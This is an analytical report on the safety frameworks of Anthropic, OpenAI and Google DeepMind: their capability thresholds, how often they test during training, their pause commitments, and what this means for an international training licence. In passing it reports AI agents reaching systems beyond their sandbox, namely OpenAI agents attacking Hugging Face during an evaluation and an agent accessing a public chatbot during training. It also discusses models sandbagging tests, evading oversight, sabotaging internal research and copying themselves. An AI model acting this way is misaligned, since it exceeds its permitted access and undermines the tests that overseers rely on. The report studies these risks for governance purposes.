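# Development and deployment thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks, and what they suggest for international licences

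## The three frameworks and the stages of a model's life

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer describes abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as significant help with building a biological weapon. It sets out the safeguards the developer should have in place before it goes on training, using or releasing a model with such an ability. METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the first framework into effect that September. Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish one, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

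The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but lawmakers have since built on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that do so. The three oldest frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have the longest record of revision. They offer anyone drafting an international licence for training frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) a set of rules that companies have already tried to follow.

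### From pre-training to release

Developers start building a frontier model with pre-training. A neural network processes an enormous body of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal values, called weights, until the network predicts the next piece of data well. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but follows instructions poorly. Post-training makes it useful. Part of this is training on examples of good answers, and a growing part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing software and the algorithm strengthens behaviour that scores well. Many of these tasks give the model tools and a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which to use them, so the model already takes actions during post-training.

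During training, developers evaluate intermediate copies of the model, known as checkpoints. They also evaluate the finished version. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff examine checkpoints after each post-training run for gains large enough to call for a full assessment, and they carry out a full assessment before a new model's first release. Internal deployment comes next, when the developer's own staff and systems use the model for real work, which can include building its successor. Release makes the model available outside the company, to selected partners or to everyone.

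OpenAI's November 2026 post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides a model's life into three broader stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. Training and testing both fall within the research stage, so a review at the end of that stage would come after much of the training is over. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) addresses this gap, arguing that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

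In practice, models also go through these stages more than once. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it noted in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A released model can go back to post-training and be released again as a new version. Google DeepMind treats such versions as one model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, and decides after each substantial change whether to repeat the full assessment. This pattern is awkward for a regulator, who would see one pre-training run followed by an open-ended series of smaller runs and releases.

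### Three routes to harm

A model can do serious damage through theft of its weights, misuse by people with access, or its own actions. These risks arise at different stages of the model's life.

A model's weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. A thief with a copy can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. An early checkpoint is of little use, but the weights become more valuable as training proceeds and remain worth stealing for as long as the developer keeps them secret. Google DeepMind therefore makes adequate security a condition for further development as well as for deployment. It states its security goals on a scale from RAND, an American research institute, and recommends levels from slightly above 2 to 4, depending on the capability. The same measures also guard against a model copying itself out of the company's systems.

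The risk of misuse depends on who can use a model. Before release, only the company's own people can, so exposure rises when outsiders get access, and it rises much further with a public launch than with a trial among a few trusted partners. The frameworks differ on how much danger remains inside the company. Google DeepMind judges that background checks and access restrictions deal adequately with employees who might misuse a model at its current misuse thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a more demanding recommendation, but for models that could automate AI research, a much higher level of capability, so the two companies disagree less than they seem to. It recommends that a developer argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not get significant help towards a catastrophe, and that the developer's controls bind the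 chief executive too. Part of the reason is that internal tools may carry fewer restrictions than public products.

The actions a model can take itself depend on which systems it can access, and it can gain access without being released. A model that only predicts text during pre-training can hardly act at all, but it can do more during reinforcement learning and testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. In a separate incident, an OpenAI agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch.

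Anthropic expects the near-term danger of sabotage by a model to come mostly from internal deployment at AI companies, where a heavily used model could influence how its successors are trained and even the evidence about their safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the main forms of misalignment the company has analysed (a model's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend) are less likely to cause a catastrophe through outside use than through use within the company. This is a developer's judgement of its own models, and it covers only risks from misalignment. If it is right, a rule that applied only at release would come too late to address the danger from internal use.

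Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can misuse a model depends on the safeguards and how the developer tests them. In his view, the risk of losing control depends instead on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it is willing, or obliged, to hold the model back.

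### Threshold, test, safeguard, decision

The frameworks share an if-then structure. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before taking the next step. The "if" is a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability. The developer uses tests to determine whether a model has reached the threshold, and someone with authority decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

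Google DeepMind describes the sequence in the most detail. For its threshold on help with high-impact cyberattacks, for example, staff run "early warning evaluations" that imitate the relevant threats and give the model the tools and computing time that a serious attacker might add. They set an alert threshold slightly below the real one, because a model might otherwise pass the real one before the next full assessment. An alert leads to closer analysis and a response plan. If the model has reached the real threshold, staff develop security measures for the weights and deployment measures such as monitoring, user verification and training the model to refuse. They then estimate the remaining risk and support the estimate with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. The company can release the model only after an internal governance body agrees.

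The test seldom gives a clear yes or no. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the higher of the company's two cyber thresholds. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations. OpenAI was reporting under its framework that it was no longer confident the model was below the threshold, although it had not established that the model had crossed it.

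The frameworks differ most in which step has to wait for safeguards. A deployment threshold requires a developer to have safeguards before it puts a model into use, while a development threshold requires them for training to continue, even if the developer has no plans to release the model. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before deployment at its High threshold, and during development as well at its Critical threshold. At Google DeepMind, the step that has to wait depends on how the model could lead to harm. Anthropic's current policy ties reaching a threshold less closely to a required response, since it separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and no longer contains the earlier commitment to pause.

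Across the industry, rules for deployment are slightly more common than rules for development. METR found safeguards for deployment in all twelve policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. It made this count before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

### The versions and who decides

The table gives the dates when Anthropic's versions took effect and when the other two companies published or last updated theirs. OpenAI's line starts with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023).

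| Framework | First version | Later versions | Names of thresholds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | v1.0, September 19, 2023 | v2.0, October 15, 2024; v2.1, March 31, 2025; v2.2, May 14, 2025; v3.0, February 24, 2026; v3.1, April 2, 2026; v3.2, April 29, 2026; v3.3, May 26, 2026; v3.4, July 8, 2026 | Capability or usage thresholds, each named after its danger (for example "Automated R&D in key domains") | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve when the case rests heavily on comparison with other developers' models |
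| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Beta, December 18, 2023 | v2, April 15, 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | High and Critical | OpenAI's leadership, on the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework | v1.0, May 17, 2024 | v2.0, February 4, 2025; v3.0, September 22, 2025; v3.1, April 17, 2026 | Critical Capability Levels (CCLs); since v3.1 also Tracked Capability Levels, for lesser but still significant harm | The "appropriate governance function", which the framework does not name |

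The last version in each row appears to be the current one as of early December 2026. OpenAI's framework is the least settled. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that a rewrite was coming, but no successor to version 2 seems to have appeared. In November, nineteen months after version 2, OpenAI described new processes, namely reviews between stages and safety cases, so its practice is now ahead of its written framework.

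Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a framework has changed. Anthropic's version 2.2 amended only one footnote in version 2.1, but the amendment removed all sophisticated insiders from the thieves its security standard had to stop. Version 3.4 corrected typing errors and also revised the threshold for automated research. A licence that required a developer to follow its own framework would therefore have to specify the version.

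Some related documents are easy to confuse with these frameworks. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose in May 2026, but kept its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls "the foundation" of its approach.

All three companies make the final decision themselves. Anthropic gives the most detail about who decides, and in some cases requires approval from both its Board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google DeepMind gives the least detail, and the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises its new governance section as thin and its external accountability as limited.

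### A licence that does not exist yet

An international licence for frontier training would require a developer to get permission before training a model above an agreed size or capability, under rules shared by several states. An international body could grant the licence, or national regulators could grant it under a treaty and recognise one another's decisions. The licence would carry conditions, inspectors would check compliance, and the regulator could suspend or withdraw it. No such licence exists. Even SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, does not require them to get permission to train.

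The companies' own writing partly supports the idea. Anthropic thinks its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate, and if countries harmonised their standards of evidence. Google DeepMind warns that some of its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant developers offered similar protection. InfoCom reported on December 1, 2026 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that their safeguards are sufficient each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. Their proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

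If states agreed to license frontier training, the simplest design would be one approval, before training starts, that also covers everything the developer later does with the model. This has some merit, because stolen weights are dangerous whether or not the model is on sale, and a developer that has paid for a training run will press hard to release the result. But nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and the safeguards against misuse depend on who will get access and on what terms. Several approvals would let the regulator decide on better evidence, but they would cause delay and disputes about where one stage ends and the next begins. It is also unclear whether approval should attach to a model at all. Anthropic now reports on risk every three to six months, for its models taken together, and does not tie these reports to individual releases.

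Should one approval cover both training and release, or should a developer have to seek approval again along the way, and if so, when?

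## How a capability threshold is defined and tested

A regulator approving a model at several stages would need to know roughly what the model could do at each stage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each described the capabilities they worry about and how they test for them.

### Three dangers in three frameworks

All three companies have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for cyberattack, but Anthropic does not. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research. The table below gives each threshold's definition, with the step that has to wait for safeguards in brackets. The definitions from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are the oldest in the table.

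| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Known weapons: significant help to people with basic technical training. Novel weapons: a substitute for the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. (No fixed step) | High: meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. (Deployment) Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without human help. (Development and deployment) | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale; also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. (Development for security, release for misuse safeguards) |
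| Cyberattack | None | High: automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. (Deployment) Critical: builds working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a broad goal. (Development and deployment) | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. (Development for security, release for misuse safeguards) |
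| Automated AI research | Could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles because of automation. (No fixed step) | High: worth a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher. (Security controls only) Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. (Development and deployment) | Acceleration: has already sped up AI progress substantially. Automation: can do the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at similar cost. (Development for security, release and high-risk internal use for other safeguards) |

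OpenAI's Critical level is the clearest development threshold in the table. Its High level is mainly a deployment threshold, but OpenAI also requires security controls during development at that level. For models at the High level for cyberattack, OpenAI also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use.

Google DeepMind uses the same threshold as a development threshold for security and a deployment threshold for other safeguards. Anthropic's thresholds are neither, because reaching one does not by itself delay training or release.

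The definitions also use different baselines. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic suggests, for novel weapons, a world with only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline stops the threshold from drifting upwards as public models improve. If testers instead compared each model with last year's, successive small gains could add up to a dangerous ability without any one model appearing to add much.

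The companies also measure harm differently. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19, and Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe". The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's. States that wanted a common threshold would have to agree on whom the model helps, what baseline that help is measured against, and how much harm could follow.

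### What a test can show

Nobody can test directly whether a model would enable a novice to build a biological weapon, so developers use indirect tests. OpenAI runs automated evaluations with "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. Its biological tests cover five stages of creating a threat, from the idea to the release of the agent, and include questions such as how to fix a failed laboratory process. If the scores leave doubt, the company's Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a study in a real laboratory. The group then judges all the evidence together, so a high score does not automatically lead it to conclude that the model has reached the capability threshold.

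Testers also have to draw out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organises its work). It still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to use the same model. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI would then either find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

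Before training starts, a developer can only forecast a model's capabilities from earlier models and the planned amount of computation. In 2024 Anthropic concluded that the science of evaluation was too immature for a developer to predict how large a safety margin to leave below a threshold. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it would be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because of the "emergent complexity" at each new level of capability.

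During training, developers can test checkpoints, but a checkpoint's behaviour is less settled, and it may lack the post-training that would bring out its abilities. OpenAI considers alignment less certain at this stage and relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. After training, testers can give the actual model tools and give outside experts access to it. These tests are much more informative than a forecast but still incomplete. Google DeepMind, for example, expects any acceleration of AI research to come from systems of models built into working practices rather than from a single model, and testers may not be able to reproduce such a system before people start using it.

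### How often to test during training

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, relied on tests specified in advance and a 6x buffer. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so a run with five times the computation and algorithms twice as efficient counts as a 10x increase.

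A 6x buffer works well with a full assessment at every 4x increase in training. A model that just avoids setting off the alarm is 6x short of the threshold, so after another 4x of training it is still short by a factor of 1.5 at the next assessment. This calculation assumes that testers can convert a test score into a distance from the threshold, but Anthropic decided that they could not do so with confidence.

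Anthropic's October 2024 policy dropped the buffer and the prespecified tests. It required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, and to renew the assessment at every fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The previous time limit of three months had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the Board to approve them beforehand.

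A training run that ends at 100 times its starting effective compute would pass checkpoints at 4x, 16x and 64x, and end before the next one at 256x. If the developer adds computation at a steady rate and the algorithms do not change, the three checkpoints fall about 3%, 15% and 64% of the way through. More than a third of the computation comes after the last checkpoint, but it increases effective compute by a factor of only about 1.6. This spacing is sensible if each fourfold increase in effective compute brings a similar gain in ability. An inspector following it would visit twice early in the run and once well into its second half. Counting compute also misses much of what happens in post-training, which is why the 2024 policy needed a time limit as well.

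Anthropic abandoned this cadence in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, and has not restored it since. Its regular Risk Reports cover models already in public or internal use. Between reports, Anthropic publishes an analysis of a model when it releases one significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also does so within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Neither duty applies to a model still in training. The 100x run could therefore finish without the policy requiring any assessment of the model, although Anthropic may well test it along the way.

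The other two companies leave themselves some discretion too. OpenAI commits to testing an "appropriate checkpoint" if its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release. Google DeepMind usually checks a model after a post-training run ends, which an outsider could identify more easily than a change in a company's forecast.

### Early warnings and lesser harms

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds for its early-warning evaluations serve much the same purpose as Anthropic's old buffer. Between full assessments, staff may run lighter versions of the same tests on new checkpoints. If progress speeds up, Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust the alert threshold.

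The developer may also adjust the threshold after an alert if it finds that the model is still far from the dangerous level and that the risks remain acceptable. This is reasonable when the test was too easy. But it would be a weak basis for a licence, because the developer whose model triggered the alert could also decide that the threshold was too low.

Google DeepMind treats automated research differently from misuse. Tests for misuse have to allow for attackers who might work harder than the company's testers to get dangerous help out of a model. But the company does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it also uses records of its own progress as evidence. A regulator would need access to those internal records to check the company's conclusion.

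In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels, for abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. Unlike an alert threshold, a Tracked Capability Level marks an ability that is itself dangerous. A model that reaches one needs a risk assessment and proportionate safeguards, but not the full safety case. One of the two levels concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its definition differs from that of the critical level mainly in the scale of harm. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the earlier response but notes that the company does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

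The other level concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it can learn about its surroundings and evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. The company then carries out periodic assessments that take high-risk internal uses into account. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the reasoning the model writes out as it works. The same commentary calls this arguably the most important Tracked Capability Level to get right, and criticises its definition as vague because it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the level.

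### Automated research as a rate of progress

Automated research is especially hard to test because all three companies define it partly by the speed of AI progress, which nobody can measure by examining a single model. Under Anthropic's definition, revised in July 2026, the threshold is met if its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It is also met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress probably related to automation.

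Anthropic sets three conditions for a dramatic acceleration. First, it must observe or expect overall AI capabilities to progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computation, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Third, the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

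Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use 3x more computation and make their algorithms 3x more efficient, for a combined 9x gain in effective compute. Two such years would give a gain of 9 × 9, or 81x, so a doubled rate would mean an 81x gain in one year, rather than 18x. More generally, if effective compute normally grows by a factor of *g* each year, it would grow by *g*² at a doubled rate. Doubling researchers' productivity may speed up progress by much less, for instance if their experiments still have to wait for chips.

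OpenAI's measure for its Critical level is far more demanding. A generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, would have to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace would have to last for several months. Five times Anthropic's example rate, sustained for a year, would give 9⁵, or about 59,000x. Google DeepMind asks only whether AI use has accelerated progress "substantially". A treaty that simply referred to automated AI research could therefore take effect at very different rates of progress, depending on whose definition the states adopted.

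In its July revision, Anthropic also settled an internal question about whether the threshold would be met if AI tools made progress much faster but other factors slowed it, so that the overall rate stayed constant. Anthropic decided that it would not, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems at an increasing pace. This choice is coherent, but a company could come to depend heavily on AI systems for research without meeting the acceleration test. Anthropic had already revised the threshold in April, and in July it acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

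Evidence published in November shows the difficulty. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's version of an index that combines benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be well below or well above double. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused it.

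The same uncertainty applies to the models Anthropic had in July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so other experts cannot easily check the conclusion.

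On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. One day earlier, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about one model and the announcement is about the direction of the company's research.

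Anthropic's use of expected progress partly offsets the delay in measuring a rate. Earlier that month, the company had admitted that it did not always recognise accelerations immediately and might miss one in future, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. But a company can meet such a threshold even if its newest model has not, which makes the threshold hard to attach to a licence for one training run. A regulator would probably have to assess the whole company at regular intervals.

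### When a company cannot rule out a danger

The companies often have to decide whether a model has reached a threshold before the evidence is clear. One method is precautionary classification, in which a company treats a model as having reached a threshold because it cannot show that the model has not. The August 2026 finding on Astra rested on such doubt, and eleven days later OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described only "preliminary evidence" that the model might meet the Critical level for cyberattack. Anthropic had switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 for a similar reason. Under its 2024 requirement for an affirmative case, too, a developer that could not show that its model was safely below the threshold could not continue as before.

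The main advantage of requiring a developer to rule out danger is that weak tests count against it. If a regulator had to prove that a model was dangerous, the developer could benefit from testing it badly. The rule also allows action before an accident or attack shows that the model is dangerous.

A rule that applies whenever a company "cannot rule out" a danger is imprecise, because the phrase does not express a definite probability. One company might use it for a 5% chance and another for a 40% chance, and no finite set of tests can exclude a danger completely. As models improve, more of them will do well on every substitute test, so a strict version of the rule would eventually apply to nearly all frontier models and no longer help a regulator tell them apart. While companies apply the rule to themselves, they also decide how much doubt is enough to trigger it, knowing that a positive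 finding may create months of work for them.

This is a problem for a regulator who needs a bright line, a rule whose breach everyone can recognise. It is hard to penalise a developer fairly for crossing a capability threshold when METR and Anthropic can study the same records and remain unsure whether Anthropic has crossed it. A more workable line would use something an inspector can observe, such as the amount of computation used, the end of a post-training run or an agreed score on an agreed test. A developer that crossed that line would have to submit a case that its model was below the dangerous level, and wait for the regulator to accept it. The regulator would still need judgement to assess the case, but both sides would know when the duty began.

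Every observable measure has its own weakness. Computation misses many gains from post-training. OpenAI favours basing limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but the company's chief scientist has conceded that it is hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom. Agreed tests go out of date. Anthropic replaced its own prespecified tests after thirteen months, so a treaty that listed particular tests would need a technical body with the power to change them without new negotiations between states.

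## The written conditions for continuing to train

When a company decides that a model has reached a capability threshold, its staff still need to know whether they may continue training it. In an early edition of its comparison, METR found conditions for halting development in all three policies it examined, but the companies' rules have since diverged.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In 2023 Anthropic used the term AI Safety Level (ASL) both for a class of models and for the safeguards that class needed. A model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon was an ASL-3 model and needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause training if its models gained abilities faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place. The commitment applied whether or not the company meant to release the model, so ASL-3 worked as a development threshold. Anthropic also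 promised to define the tests for the next level by the time it developed models at the current one. Otherwise a model could have reached a level for which the company had no rule.

In October 2024 Anthropic retained its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but set out the ASL-3 safeguards as two standards, a Security Standard for theft of the weights and a Deployment Standard for misuse. Only the Security Standard governed further training. If a model required that standard and Anthropic did not yet meet it, the company would not train another model of similar or greater ability. It would track the new model's capabilities during pre-training and pause training if they reached the existing model's. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could avoid a pause by approving interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights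 on an isolated network.

Anthropic's Deployment Standard required safeguards for general access to withstand intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat them. It required only access controls and monitoring for internal use, safety testing and use by sufficiently trusted people.

This division suits theft and misuse better than it suits a model's own actions, which can do harm during training even if the weights are secure. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic therefore also required an argument for safety, as it had no list of safeguards to prescribe. The requirement, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), was that the company make "an affirmative case" that identified the main risks from misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them to an acceptable level.

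Two other changes made the policy less likely to stop training. The first version required stronger safeguards for models capable of autonomous replication, meaning they could copy themselves and keep themselves running. In 2024 Anthropic made this ability a checkpoint that prompted more testing and faster preparation, explaining that the ability it had originally described did not call for ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance, because dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. These models would need safeguards beyond ASL-3, which Anthropic had not yet specified.

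### Why Anthropic gave up fixed safeguards

In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with making it treat safeguards as requirements for launching and training models. It said it had built better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to comply, and had put ASL-3 into practice at reasonable cost. But it gave three reasons for rewriting the policy.

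Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. The political climate had also turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic pointed to RAND's highest security level, SL5, which RAND describes as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

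The last reason is the strongest argument against a fixed list. A company that promises safeguards it cannot build must eventually stop, break its promise or redefine the safeguards. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The ambiguity of the tests is a weaker reason for removing a pause. Anthropic had dealt with that ambiguity by adopting ASL-3 as a precaution, and the safeguard requirement worked even though the evidence did not persuade outsiders.

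Since version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic has recommended, for each capability threshold, that any frontier developer make "a strong argument" that a particular kind of catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. The safeguards listed after each recommendation are examples of what the argument will probably need. Anthropic explains that it cannot yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be sufficient. It acknowledges that, with this flexibility, developers may disagree widely about what a good argument looks like.

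Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It promises to delay development only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, although in April 2026 it clarified that it might also pause in others. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Axios in November that it had delayed a stage of pre-training to strengthen safety. The current policy allowed that delay but did not clearly require it.

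The Risk Reports do put some pressure on these decisions. In each one, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. It must also keep to the safeguards it describes, or record and report noteworthy departures, usually in the next report. Anthropic therefore still describes its safeguards in writing, but it can change that description as it goes along. For training, the reports require the company to give reasons later, but set no condition it must meet before the next training step.

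### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI used separate thresholds for deployment and further development from the start, although it measured them differently in 2023. In the beta version of its framework, OpenAI scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It scored each model both with and without safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below.

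For example, if a model scored critical for cyberattack before safeguards and high after them, OpenAI could continue training it but not deploy it. If the model still scored critical after safeguards, OpenAI could continue only work that improved safety. OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that a model at the critical level would not begin critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. It promised to harden security against theft earlier, by the time a model scored high without safeguards.

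The beta version also allowed the company to act on a forecast. In one hypothetical scenario, staff discover a better way of prompting a model and project that its successor will reach critical cyber ability within six months, once training ends. OpenAI then stops training the successor until it has safeguards that would bring the score back to high. Staff test monthly, and an outside auditor checks the result before any training that would take the model to the critical level.

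A training rule of this kind depends on tests during the run. OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute more than doubled, and after major algorithmic breakthroughs. A run that increased effective compute 100-fold would pass six checkpoints at that interval, compared with three at Anthropic's later interval of fourfold increases. OpenAI's 2025 framework no longer gives a fixed interval.

Under the double scoring, staff repeated the capability tests with the model's safeguards in place, so a model trained to refuse dangerous questions could receive a low risk score even if a determined user could get round the refusals. In 2025 OpenAI called this approach "flawed" and began to assess each safeguard separately. It also reduced the four levels to two, High and Critical.

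For the security controls that a model at the High threshold needs during development, OpenAI gives a list in version 2 that includes:

- strict limits on who can access the model, with multi-factor authentication
- several layers of protection around networks and data centres
- approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure
- continuous monitoring, with staff on call at all hours
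- regular checks by outside auditors

OpenAI does not state that training must stop if these controls are late.

At Critical, OpenAI must stop further development until it has specified what safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard. It must also have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, whatever its plans for release. Version 2 omits the 2023 exception for work that improves safety, so a literal reading would stop that work too.

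OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On September 1, 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to do so. That post, rather than a revised framework, described the safeguards required for critical capabilities, so it is hard to tell from the framework when the halt for Astra should have ended.

### Which abilities stop training

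Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI changed which abilities count as Critical, and this matters as much as the wording of the halt. Shortly after the first version appeared, the blogger thezvi argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the Critical thresholds were too high, given how much could go wrong if the company misjudged them. OpenAI then raised or removed the thresholds in most areas.

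| Ability | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Helps anyone, even without training, to create a known biological weapon | Critical | Not listed under Critical; High covers help to novices |
| Finds and exploits unknown software flaws without human help | Critical if it can do so across all software projects | Critical if it can do so in many well-defended critical systems |
| Survives and copies itself outside the company with little instruction | Critical | Subject of research, with no halt attached |
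| Carries out AI research without human help | Critical; finding and validating a twofold gain in computing efficiency is one example | Critical if it is a superhuman research agent, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |
| Persuades almost anyone to act against their own interests | Critical | Outside the framework |

Cyberattack is the exception, because the 2025 wording, "many" systems, is easier to meet than the 2023 wording, "all" software. Astra reached Critical in this area. OpenAI described its ability in terms close to the 2025 wording, so Astra might not have met that part of the 2023 definition. Under the 2023 definition, a model could also reach Critical by planning novel attacks from a broad goal, and OpenAI kept that criterion almost unchanged.

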